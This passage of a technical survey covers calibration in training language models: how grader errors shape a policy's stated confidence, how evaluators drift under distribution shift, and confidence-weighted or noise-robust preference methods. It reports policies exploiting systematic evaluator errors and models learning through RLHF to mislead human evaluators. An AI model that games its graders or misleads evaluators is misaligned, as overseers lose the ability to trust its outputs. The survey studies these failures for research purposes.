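The error is easy to correct, however, if the developer knows the two rates. As long as FPR and FNR add up to less than 1, a better answer always gets a higher number, so the policy's confidence ranks its answers correctly and its AUROC is unaffected. One can recover the true chance from the stated confidence $s$ as

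$$p=\frac{s-\mathrm{FPR}}{1-\mathrm{FPR}-\mathrm{FNR}}.$$

For the AI verifier, a stated 0.44 converts back to 0.2.

The same errors do much less harm to accuracy. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the verdicts on 40% of the training questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% after training on correct verdicts. If such a grader also scored stated confidence, and the policy could not tell which questions had reversed verdicts, the best number to state for an answer with probability $p$ of being right would be $0.4+0.2p$. That is 0.44 for an answer with a 20% chance of being right and 0.58 for one with a 90% chance, so the policy could get much better at mathematics while learning almost nothing useful about its own confidence.

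These figures are predictions that the experiments described here do not test directly. Tan and colleagues list the leakage of grading errors into confidence as a limitation, and Damani and colleagues restricted their mathematics data partly to avoid such errors. Their HotpotQA run used a less reliable grader, which accepted an answer only if it matched the reference text exactly. Because this grader rejects correct answers that are worded differently, the derivation predicts a somewhat underconfident policy. The reported ECE of 0.03 would not show this underconfidence, because the test also used exact matching. The noise experiments in Gupta and Joshi's table of training outcomes measure accuracy, reward or cheating, but not calibration.

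The closest support comes from Bereket and Leskovec's simulation, described above, in which policies trained without GRPO's division learned the underlying probabilities almost exactly from single random outcomes. A grader's random errors should have the same effect as any other randomness in the outcome. A direct test would be to train policies with RLCR while reversing a known share of the verdicts, and compare their stated confidence with the true answers.

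The weakest assumption is that errors do not depend on the response or the question. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. If the AI verifier in the table rejected 49% of right answers on hard questions and still accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, a policy with a true chance of 0.2 would learn to state 0.37 instead of 0.44. The extra rejections would offset some of the overconfidence. But no single formula could then correct the stated confidence on all questions, because the same stated number would correspond to different true chances on hard and easy problems. Errors that depend on wording are more dangerous, because the policy can change its wording during training to get more wrong answers accepted, which would raise its stated confidence.

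## Evaluator calibration under distribution shift

The formula for the confidence a policy learns from an imperfect evaluator assumes that the evaluator's error rates are fixed, but training tends to change them. Each update alters the responses the evaluator has to score and favours those it mistakenly scored highly. An evaluator can therefore pass a calibration test before training and fail the same test afterwards. It can become overconfident, but it can also become underconfident when the policy is right more often than the answers used for calibration.

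### How selection inflates scores

Suppose the true quality of a response and the evaluator's error are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score is their sum, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}$. A policy writes 16 responses, and we keep the one with the highest score. The largest of 16 standard normal values is 1.77 on average, and half of the variation in scores comes from quality, so for the winning response

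$$\mathbb{E}[\text{score}] = 1.77\sqrt{2} = 2.50, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{quality}] = \tfrac{1}{2}\times 2.50 = 1.25.$$

The evaluator's errors average zero over all 16 responses but 1.25 on the highest-scoring one. With 1,000 responses, the expected score rises to 4.58 and the expected quality to 2.29, so a wider search finds better responses, but the evaluator overrates them by more. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that if the errors have variance $v$ and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the evaluator overrates the highest-scoring of $K$ responses by at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$ on average, apart from any constant offset.

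In this example, an evaluator that reported half of each score would be calibrated, since the winner would score 1.25 and be worth 1.25. It would still pick the same response, so calibration corrects our estimate of the winner's value without improving the choice.

Training has a similar effect on a larger scale. The penalised objective reweights responses by $e^{r/\beta}$, which *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) calls exponential tilting. This turns reward modelling into a prediction problem with exponential weights. Suppose one in 10,000 of the starting policy's responses has a flaw that the evaluator misses, and these responses score 1 point above all the others. At $\beta=0.1$, tilting multiplies their odds by about 22,000, and they make up 69% of the optimal policy's responses. A calibration test on 1,000 responses from the starting policy has a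 90% chance of containing none of these flawed responses.

In this example, training does not make the evaluator worse at judging a given response. Among responses to the same prompt, tilting depends only on the score, so the fraction of good responses at each score stays the same. Training changes the share of responses at each score, and ECE weights its bins by that share. An error that once affected 0.01% of responses now affects most of them. Real training can harm calibration further, because updating a network's weights can lead it to write things that the starting policy would almost never have written.

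Lukas Fluri calls the general problem error-regret mismatch in his summary of a 2025 conference paper written with Leon Lang, Joar Skalse and others. If a bad policy's responses make up less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the training data, a reward model can have an average error below $\varepsilon$ on that data and still rank that policy as the best. A similar result holds when there is a penalty for leaving the starting policy, though the bad responses must then be rarer. These worst-case proofs show that such a reward model can exist, but not how often ordinary training produces one.

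### Tests on unfamiliar text and tasks

The simplest way to study distribution shift is to change the evaluator's inputs without training a policy. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) did this in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They used a small reward model that compares summaries, and translated the source texts, the summaries or both from English into French, Spanish and German.

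| Source text | Summaries | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 0.145 |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 0.108 |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 0.200 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 0.198 |

Unfamiliar responses hurt the reward model more than unfamiliar prompts did. This matters because training usually keeps the prompts fixed and changes the responses. In a second test, the researchers randomly inserted, deleted and replaced words in the summaries. With a few changes, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. With many changes, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on the original text. It is unclear whether people's preferences still apply to such heavily scrambled summaries.

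The reward model was thus most overconfident on text that was only slightly unfamiliar, which is the kind a policy is likely to write early in training. However, translation and random edits are poor substitutes for optimisation, which searches for high scores. LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar summaries by their low rewards, and reached an AUROC of 0.73 on translated ones. That detector seems unsuited to monitoring training, because a policy learns to earn high rewards and the detector would therefore rate its responses as more familiar as they drifted.

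A correction to an evaluator's confidence can also fail when the task changes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, fitted corrections to AI judges on one kind of task and applied them to another. Their main test covered 448 transfers, using eight open judges with 1 to 7 billion parameters and eight domains, including mathematics, code and summarisation. The table gives the harm rate, the share of transfers in which the judge's corrected confidence had a worse Brier score than its original confidence.

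| Correction | Fitted on the old task | Fitted on 16 labels from the new task |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Platt scaling | 0.34 | 0.12 |

The paper's abstract compares 0.34 with 0.09, but those results differ in both labels and method. The new labels made little difference to temperature scaling, and the confidence intervals overlap almost entirely. They helped Platt scaling much more, probably because its shift parameter, $b$, partly reflects how often answers were right on the old task and can therefore become outdated. Temperature scaling has no such parameter.

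Correcting a stronger judge with old data was riskier because its raw confidence was better. For four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling fitted on the old task did harm in 55% of transfers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same method raised the Brier score by 0.052 on average, while a correction using 16 labels from the new task lowered the score by the same amount and did no harm in any transfer. Each domain had only 40 questions, so the averages are more reliable than the result of any single transfer.

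The change in accuracy between tasks predicts these failures weakly, if at all. In the main test, the size of that change had a correlation of 0.25 with the harm done by Platt scaling, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.55. When a different model wrote the answers, the correlation was 0.09. Calibration can change even when accuracy does not. For example, a judge might give half of the answers a 25% chance of being right and the other half a 75% chance. If those chances are exact in one domain and reversed in another, accuracy is 50% in each, but the judge is perfectly calibrated in the first and off by 50 percentage points on every answer in the second.

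Whether a correction transfers also depends on the judge. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted Platt scaling to mathematics answers and applied it to general knowledge, science, code and instruction following. In all four domains, it lowered the ECE of their decision model but raised the ECE of the judge whose confidence was read from token probabilities, from 0.199 to 0.300 on instruction following. The decision model remained overconfident about code after the correction, with an ECE of 0.142. Refitting the scaling on 100 code answers lowered this to 0.090.

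### A judge's calibration during training

Agnihotri and Kapoor then trained policies on both judges and recorded whether each response was correct. Both judges run on Qwen3.8-27B and received the same prompt. The researchers calibrated each judge once, on 1,024 mathematics answers written by four other models, and left it unchanged. The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, trained for 100 steps on 5,584 mathematics problems using GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. One control run used exact answer checking, and another used random rewards. The last column of the table gives each judge's ECE on the 25,600 responses that the policy wrote during that judge's training run.

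| Reward | Policy's accuracy on MATH-500 | Judge's on-policy ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.2% | |
| Random | 72.8% | |
| Token-probability judge | 75.5% | 0.141 |
| Decision model | 76.8% | 0.074 |
| Exact answer checking | 76.9% | |

The decision model's calibration error was about half the other judge's, but neither was overconfident on average. The decision model's mean reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's accuracy throughout training, and the other judge's stayed 9 to 13 points below. The gaps did not widen or change sign, so there is no evidence that the policy learned to write answers that either judge overrated, although a hundred steps is a short run.

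Better calibration did not clearly improve the policy. Accuracy differed by 1.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 3.1. Evaluating one saved policy twice gave 73.9% and 74.9%, so the difference could easily be noise. GRPO also limits how much calibration can matter because it subtracts the group's average reward. A judge that scores every answer to a question 10 points too low therefore produces the same training signal as an exact one. In 57% of the groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so a better judge had little to distinguish.

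In a separate run, Agnihotri and Kapoor used only the 1,758 problems that the starting policy solved in at most three of eight attempts. The decision model became overconfident on these problems, giving answers an average 28% chance of being correct when only 17% were. Its ECE of 0.11 equals this gap, so it must have been overconfident at nearly every level of confidence. It still separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.89. After 50 training steps, a policy trained on the decision model's scores, with partial credit for correct steps, reached 74.1% on MATH-500, compared with 75.3% for exact answer checking. The interval for the difference again includes zero.

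The mix of questions probably explains both results. About 36% of the answers used for calibration were right. If 17% are right instead, and right and wrong answers otherwise score as before, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of correctness by

$$\frac{0.17/0.83}{0.36/0.64} = 0.36,$$

so an answer that the judge rates at 50% should get 27%. On the full set of problems, the policy was right much more often than the calibration answers were, and the same reasoning predicts the underconfidence found there. The share of wrong answers that the decision model accepted stayed at 9% to 10% throughout the hard run, so its overconfidence did not come from the policy learning to exploit it.

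This adjustment won't work for every change of task. In the cross-domain audit, correcting for a change in the share of right answers worsened the average Brier score, which suggests that the evaluator scores also changed between domains. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose refitting on about 100 hard answers, but have not tested this.

Their experiment used one random seed and one small policy, and it tested only mathematics. The authors work for FuturixAI, which built the decision model. They did not measure the policy's own calibration, so the results cannot show whether a better-calibrated judge trains a better-calibrated policy.

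### Errors that a policy can learn to cause

Whether a policy exploits an evaluator depends on the kind of errors the evaluator makes. Gupta and Joshi's survey separates random errors from systematic ones. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the response is right, so the policy can't raise it by changing its wording. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that random errors mostly slow learning, provided the verifier accepts right answers more often than wrong ones.

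A systematic error depends on some feature of the response other than its correctness. If the policy sometimes produces that feature in a wrong answer and gets rewarded for it, training makes the feature more common, and the evaluator's false-positive rate rises. In one controlled experiment in the survey, training with exact verification produced 85.6% accuracy on arithmetic problems, while training with a verifier that had a single exploitable error produced 0.6%. The policy did not exploit an error that occurred only half the time. The initial error rate is therefore a poor guide to the outcome, because a rare error that the policy can reproduce may do more harm than a common random one. A confidence correction fitted before training would also miss such an error, because the answers that fool the evaluator were rare in the data used to fit it.

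An evaluator's error rates can also change as the models it grades become more capable. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that, without reference answers, accepted 32% of wrong answers from weak models and 83% from strong ones. By the fixed-error formula, this would raise the lowest confidence an honest policy would state from 32% to 83%. Those figures compare different models, not stages of one training run. But in a run where a weak judge graded medical answers, the share of newly credited criteria that the judge had credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend.

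Human evaluators have the same problem. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people between three and ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct. After RLHF, the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and by 18 points on programming problems. The policies had become better at convincing people but not at the tasks. Ordinary optimisation for approval was enough to make the evaluators less reliable, without any training to mislead. People with more time or better tools might have caught more mistakes.

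### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

If evaluators make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of them. How much depends on how strongly their errors correlate. For $J$ evaluators whose errors each have variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

Adding evaluators shrinks the first term but not the second, which approaches $\rho\sigma^2$. The table applies this to the earlier example, in which we keep the best-scoring of 16 responses.

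| Evaluators | Correlation of errors | Expected score | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| Four | 0 | 1.97 | 1.58 |
| Four | 0.5 | 2.25 | 1.39 |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 2.16 | 1.44 |
| One with no errors | | 1.77 | 1.77 |

Four independent evaluators do better than any number of evaluators whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. Real ensembles seem to resemble the correlated case. Afrin and Shihab estimate that an ensemble of four reward models was worth about 1.5 independent ones, and Gupta and Joshi cite a panel of nine leading AI judges that was worth about two independent ones.

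Combining several reward models only partly protects against their errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles were more robust than single reward models, particularly when the members had separate pretraining runs, not just separate fine-tuning runs. But policies still exploited errors that every member shared. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by proof. Averaging helps when the members are unbiased, but members fine-tuned from the same base model may share errors that averaging can't remove.

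With longer training, a policy can learn to exploit those shared mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on the combined judgements of several models. The policy's accuracy on GSM8K rose at first and then fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising, the same pattern as with a single evaluator.

An uncertainty penalty goes a step further by lowering a response's reward when the evaluators disagree about it, for example by subtracting a multiple of the spread of their scores. The expected squared spread, assuming the evaluators use the same scale, is

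$$\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho).$$

Disagreement among evaluators falls to zero as the correlation between their errors, $\rho$, approaches 1, which is when averaging helps least. If every evaluator overrates a response by one point, their scores are the same as if the response were one point better. Detecting a shared error therefore requires evidence beyond the scores, such as a verified answer.

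Afrin and Shihab compared several ways of combining five reward models to choose the best of 32 answers to each GSM8K problem. Selecting by the plain average gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the 120 test problems, and adding an uncertainty penalty gave 10.8%, a difference of one problem. About 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32. The five-model average beat single models by 2.8 percentage points and overestimated the quality of the selected answers by less. Only 3% of the answers, all written by a small model, were correct, so this test can detect only large differences between methods.

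### Refreshing the evaluator as the policy changes

The most direct remedy is to check some of the policy's current responses and update the evaluator. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*. Their policy proposed changes to how small language models are trained, and the evaluator, GPT-6 Sol, predicted how much each change would help. Testing every proposal would have required thousands of training runs, so the evaluator based its predictions on the results of 100 real experiments included in its prompt.

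With those results fixed, the evaluator's accuracy fell below the 50% expected from guessing. At step 16, it correctly ranked 72% of pairs of proposals from the policy it was training, but by step 128 it ranked only 37% correctly. In another run, the researchers periodically carried out the evaluator's highest-rated proposals and added the real results to its prompt. This evaluator still ranked 61% of pairs correctly at step 128.

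The two evaluators were judging different policies by then, which could account for part of the gap. Lin and colleagues therefore tested the evaluator with each set of results on the same proposals from step 96. It ranked 61% of pairs correctly with the updated results and 46% with the original ones, so updating the results improved its accuracy.

One of the evaluator's mistakes illustrates the selection effect. It wrongly predicted that a change to the optimiser, the algorithm that updates a model's weights, would help in one family of models. With the fixed evaluator, that change's share of the policy's proposals for the family rose from 30% to 79% by step 64. In the other run, the first update added the change's poor results to the prompt, and its share fell to 8%.

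The improvement also depended on which proposals the researchers tested. On new tasks, testing the highest-rated proposals led to an average improvement of 17.1 thousandths of a bit per byte of text. The improvement was 14.8 when the same number of experiments went into a larger fixed set of results, and 10.8 when the researchers tested randomly chosen proposals from the current policy. Fresh data alone was therefore not enough to beat the fixed set. The researchers suggest that random checks can miss the overrated proposals that training is about to reinforce.

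Lin and colleagues measured rankings and average overestimates, not the calibration of probabilities, and their policy did not answer factual questions. But their results show a limit of simple corrections such as temperature and Platt scaling. These can repair an evaluator that still ranks answers well, as the decision model did on hard problems, but an evaluator that ranks the policy's responses worse than chance needs new information about those responses.

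### Does the policy's own calibration carry over?

A policy can also become miscalibrated on unfamiliar questions even if its evaluator was accurate throughout training. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained two Cohere models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. They then tested the models on other mathematics problems, graduate-level science (GPQA), trivia (TriviaQA) and SimpleQA.

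The CALIBER method has the policy output its confidence twice. Before reasoning, the policy estimates its chance of solving the problem, and a squared-error reward compares this estimate with the share of correct answers in the group. After answering, it outputs a second confidence, which the reward compares with whether that answer is correct. The table gives the ECE of the second confidence and includes RLCR, which rewards only that one.

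| Policy | Mathematics | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, starting model | 0.208 | 0.419 | 0.276 | 0.720 |
| 7B, correctness only | 0.211 | 0.609 | 0.317 | 0.789 |
| 7B, RLCR | 0.092 | 0.149 | 0.161 | 0.546 |
| 7B, CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.093 | 0.082 | 0.296 |
| 30B, starting model | 0.137 | 0.248 | 0.298 | 0.887 |
| 30B, correctness only | 0.162 | 0.400 | 0.418 | 0.942 |
| 30B, RLCR | 0.029 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.437 |
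| 30B, CALIBER | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.111 | 0.399 |

Training on correctness alone raised ECE on every unfamiliar set. CALIBER's calibration carried over much better, and for the larger model it was almost as good on GPQA as on mathematics. The mathematics figures may be slightly too favorable, because the researchers used the same test problems to choose which checkpoint of each policy to report.

The remaining error can be large, as on SimpleQA, where the policies answered only about 5% of questions correctly. Adding accuracy to ECE suggests that the 7-billion-parameter CALIBER policy stated an average confidence of about 35%, and the larger one about 45%. The smaller policy's confidence was lower than its average of about 78% on mathematics, but still far too high. Its training probably included few kinds of question that it almost always got wrong, much as the decision model's calibration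 data contained too few wrong answers for the hard problems.

Finlay and colleagues also swapped the two targets, so that the target for the policy's first number was whether the particular answer was right and the target for its second was the group's success rate. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the swapped version was slightly better calibrated on mathematics (an ECE of 0.024 compared with 0.028) but much worse on SimpleQA (0.529 compared with 0.296). A calibration test on familiar questions alone would therefore have favoured the swapped version, despite its much less reliable confidence on SimpleQA.

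## Confidence as a training weight or as the reward itself

Some training methods put a confidence number directly into the loss. It can come from the policy itself or from the evaluator, as a soft label or a weight on each example. A soft label passes on the evaluator's overconfidence in full. A weight does harm mainly when the evaluator is more confident in its wrong verdicts than in its correct ones. Rewards based on the policy's own confidence can raise accuracy for a while, but they also push the policy towards certainty on questions it gets wrong.

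### Soft labels and clamping

A hard label records only which response won, and it rewards ever larger margins. A soft label gives the probability $q$ that a response is better, which sets a finite target of $\mathrm{logit}(q)$ for the margin. If 70% of people prefer response A, a judge that reports 0.95 instead of 0.7 raises the target from 0.85 to 2.94. Training fits whatever probability the judge supplies, so the loss doesn't correct the error.

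Anthropic used soft labels early, in *Constitutional AI* (2022). A language model read a written principle and two responses, then judged which response was less harmful. The researchers took the probabilities it gave to the answers "(A)" and "(B)", scaled them to sum to one, and trained a reward model on about 183,000 such labels. This worked much better than rounding the labels to 0 or 1. The researchers suspect it did because the judge's probabilities were reasonably well calibrated, as they had matched its accuracy reasonably well on a separate test.

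The probabilities became much more extreme when the judge reasoned step by step before answering. The judge usually named the better response in its reasoning, so the probability of its verdict was then close to 0 or 1. Averaging over several lines of reasoning would have given softer labels but required more computation. The researchers instead clamped the probabilities, replacing any value outside a chosen range with the nearest limit. A range of 20% to 80% helped slightly, and 40% to 60% helped more. They report that policies trained without clamping learned to give "more extreme responses".

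This is early evidence that a judge's overconfidence can change how a policy behaves, but the comparison was qualitative and did not cover the policy's confidence in its answers. It also doesn't show that calibrated labels are best. Clamping gives an obvious case and a fairly close one the same label of 0.60, which is calibrated only if the judge's verdicts are right 60% of the time. Clamping a label from 0.99 to 0.60 also reduces the target margin from 4.60 to 0.41, about an eleventh. For such pairs, this has much the same effect on the optimal policy as an elevenfold increase in $\beta$, so the benefit may have come from keeping the policy closer to its starting point.

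### Weighting examples by confidence

Another option is to keep the hard label and multiply its loss by a weight. With a weight of 0.7, the loss for a single label, $-0.7\log\sigma(\Delta)$, still falls as the margin $\Delta$ grows, so the weight slows the margin's growth but, unlike a soft label of 0.7, doesn't limit it.

When a pair has labels in both directions, weights can also move the target. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, give labels for response A the weight $g^+$ and labels for response B the weight $g^-$. If a share $q$ of the labels favours A, the best margin is

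$$\Delta^*=\log\frac{q}{1-q}+\log\frac{g^+}{g^-}.$$

If every label has the same weight, the weights don't affect the preference the model learns. But suppose 70% of the labels favour A, and the judge's confidence gives those labels a weight of 0.95 and the rest a weight of 0.5. The odds in favour of A rise from 2.33 to 2.33 × 1.9 = 4.43, so the model learns a preference of 0.82 for A instead of 0.70. This makes the model overconfident if the other 30% of labels came from people who really prefer B, but moves it closer to the truth if those labels were mistakes.

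To see when weighting helps, suppose a judge labels 100 similar pairs, each with one correct verdict, and gets 70 right. The table shows the probability that the model learns to give the correct response.

| Judge's confidence when right | Judge's confidence when wrong | Learned probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.63 |

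Weighting by confidence helps when the judge is less confident in its mistakes than in its correct judgments. It does harm when the judge is more confident in its mistakes, for example if it is most certain when a wrong answer sounds authoritative. Multiplying every confidence by the same factor changes nothing, because only the ratio between confidences matters. Real overconfidence usually pushes the values close together near 1, as in the third row, so weighting has almost no effect.

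The most drastic form of weighting discards every label below a confidence threshold. OpenAI researchers tried this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), where a small model labelled data for a larger one. They kept only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class that the small model was most confident about. The small model's confidence was typically well calibrated, yet filtering helped only when the labels were very poor, around 60% accurate, and no longer helped by 70% to 80%.

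One reason may be that filtering leaves mostly easy examples. In a separate test, the same researchers trained models on a fixed number of correctly labeled examples and varied the difficulty. Including harder examples generally raised accuracy. A confidence filter can therefore reduce accuracy even if it removes only wrong labels.

### Preference labels that may be wrong

Several versions of DPO try to allow for mistaken labels. The simplest assume that every label has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of being reversed. If a share $\eta$ of people prefer response A, the share of labels in its favour is then

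$$q=(1-\varepsilon)\,\eta+\varepsilon\,(1-\eta).$$

With $\eta=0.7$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$, this gives 0.62. Random reversals thus push the learned preference towards one half, which is underconfidence.

Conservative DPO (cDPO) applies label smoothing, so each label counts as a soft label of $1-\varepsilon$. Robust DPO (rDPO) subtracts the expected effect of the reversals instead. With $\ell(\Delta)=-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, its loss is

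$$\ell_{\mathrm{rDPO}}(\Delta)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\Delta)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-\Delta)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

The table gives the preference each method should learn in this example. One column is for a model that treats many similar pairs alike and fits their average, and the other is for a model that fits each label separately.

| Method | Fits the average | Fits each label |
|---|---|---|
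| DPO | 0.62 | 1 |
| cDPO | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| rDPO | 0.70 | 1 |

rDPO recovers the true preference on average, while cDPO adds its own smoothing to labels that noise has already weakened. For a network flexible enough to fit individual labels, the advantage reverses. cDPO stops at a finite margin, but rDPO's loss keeps falling in proportion to the margin, so it pushes towards certainty even harder than DPO does.

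Newer methods try to identify the wrong labels. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, use the policy's own implicit reward to decide whether a label is correct, reversed or close to a tie. They measure how far a pair's margin lies above or below the recent average, in standard deviations, and call this $z$. The three possibilities then receive weights proportional to

$$a_{\mathrm{clean}}\,e^{z/\tau},\qquad a_{\mathrm{flip}}\,e^{-z/\tau},\qquad a_{\mathrm{tie}}\,e^{-|z|/\tau'},$$

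where the $a$ terms are starting preferences and $\tau$ and $\tau'$ control how sharply the weights respond. The training loss mixes ordinary DPO, DPO with the label reversed, and a term that keeps the margin small. Training starts with plain DPO, and the correction grows only later and only for pairs with one clearly dominant possibility.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each label a reliability $w$ between 0 and 1. If the policy currently puts the probability that the label is correct at $p$, the method models the chance of seeing that label as

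$$w\,p+(1-w)(1-p).$$

When a label's reliability $w$ is 1, training is ordinary DPO. At one half the label is uninformative, and at 0 it is reversed. A penalty keeps $w$ at exactly 1 unless the policy contradicts the label strongly enough.

Luo and colleagues compared all five methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B. They trained on 19,852 comparisons with up to 30% of the labels reversed at random, and set the noise rate in cDPO and rDPO to the true value. The table shows how often a reward model rated each policy's responses above those of a policy trained with DPO on the original labels. Each figure is an average over three runs.

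| Method | No labels reversed | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Reliability-weighted DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The last two methods held their win rates as the labels got worse, but finding the reversed labels may not be the main reason, since both also beat DPO with no labels reversed. PLC-DPO put about 11% of its weight on the opposite of the given label and spread this evenly over correct and reversed labels. This may be partly because it compares margins with their average, so it can treat a label as suspect merely because the policy agrees with it less strongly than usual. Reliability weighting put 26% to 51% of its correction on the reversed labels, yet its win rates were no better overall.

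Win rates do not measure calibration. The reward model that chose the winners was also Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which Fein and colleagues found almost always scores plain answers above hedged ones. A policy could therefore win more often by sounding more certain.

Simulations by Luo and colleagues come closer to measuring confidence. They used a linear preference model with known parameters. The direction of the parameter vector determines which response the model prefers, and its length determines how large the margins are. When preferences were reversed at random, reliability weighting cut the overall parameter error from 0.632 to 0.381 but barely reduced the error in direction, from 0.383 to 0.378 radians. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from restoring margins that the random reversals had shrunk.

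When the reversals depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, the direction was off by 0.591 radians with DPO and 0.566 with reliability weighting, compared with 0.153 when the labels were correct. Random reversals are thus an easier test, because they weaken the correct training signal without adding a consistent wrong one. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar limit in RLVR, where a correction for random verdict errors failed on wrong reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes, even when it used the true error rates.

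Qu and colleagues learn the weights instead of assuming a fixed error rate. They choose weights that keep the policy's preference the same when a prompt is translated from English into Chinese and back. The method improved on several versions of DPO when preference labels were randomly reversed, most clearly at medium and high reversal rates. A confident, systematic mistake could pass this test, since it may well remain after translation.

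There is also a limit to what any method can learn from one label per pair. Luo and colleagues prove that, if reversed and correct labels are equally common, even a method that knows the true margin $d$ must misclassify a label with probability at least

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}.$$

If people split 70 to 30 on a pair of responses, about 30% of labels will favor the less popular one. Each of those labels could be a mistake or a real minority opinion, and there is no way to tell which from the label alone. A method that reversed them all would train the policy as if everyone preferred the more popular response. Label correction meant to remove errors can therefore make the policy overconfident about preferences.

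### Training a strong model to trust itself

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* studies how people could supervise an AI system more capable than they are. In its main experiments, a small model from the GPT-4 family stands in for the people and labels examples for a larger model. The larger model may learn to copy the labels' mistakes along with the task.

To counter this, the researchers added an auxiliary confidence loss, which rewards the strong model for agreeing with itself. On a yes-or-no question, it amounts to training towards the target

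$$(1-\alpha)\,f_w+\alpha\,\hat f,$$

where $f_w$ is the weak model's probability of "yes", and $\hat f$ is 1 if the strong model's own probability is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The threshold splits each batch in half. For the largest models, $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training. If the weak model gives "yes" 30% and the strong model is above the threshold, the target is 0.825. If the strong model is just below it, the target is 0.075.

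The researchers measured how much of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong student was recovered. If the supervisor scores 60% and the student would score 90% after training on correct labels, a student score of 84% recovers 80% of the gap. Across 22 language tasks, the new loss raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. The student also copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. When the two models were close in size, the loss helped little or slightly hurt performance.

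Higher accuracy doesn't imply better calibration here. With $\alpha=0.75$, every target lies below 0.25 or above 0.75, whatever the weak model reports. A student that fitted these targets exactly would always state at least 75% confidence, so if it were right on 60% of a group of difficult questions, it would be overconfident by at least 15 points. In practice, the student may not be able to distinguish similar questions on opposite sides of the threshold, which would make its probabilities less extreme.

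Later tests of the loss measured accuracy rather than the predicted overconfidence. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) found that the loss slightly improved GPT-2 models' accuracy at telling harmless responses from harmful ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025), training with the loss gave accuracies of 92.8%, 94.5% and 95.4% on the same task for three pairs of models, compared with 93.1%, 93.9% and 95.5% for ordinary training.

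*Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured calibration in students trained on weak labels without the extra loss. The smallest GPT-2 and Pythia models supervised larger ones using soft labels, and these supervisors were well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.042 and 0.049. As the students trained longer, their accuracy and ECE both fell toward the supervisor's. ECE fell because the larger students started out less well calibrated. This is direct evidence that soft labels pass on a supervisor's calibration, though in this case it improved the student's.

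Yao and colleagues also state a theorem that would guarantee this. For two classes, it limits the difference between the student's and supervisor's calibration errors to $\sqrt{1-e^{-D}}$, where $D$ is the KL divergence between their predictions. An exact copy of the supervisor does inherit its calibration, but the theorem fails for some near copies. Suppose half of a set of statements are true, and the supervisor gives each a 50% chance of being true, which is perfectly calibrated. A student that gives the true statements 51% and the false ones 49% has a $D$ of about 0.0002, so its calibration error should be at most 0.014. It is actually 0.49, because every statement the student rates at 51% is true and every one it rates at 49% is false.

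### Rewards from the policy's own confidence

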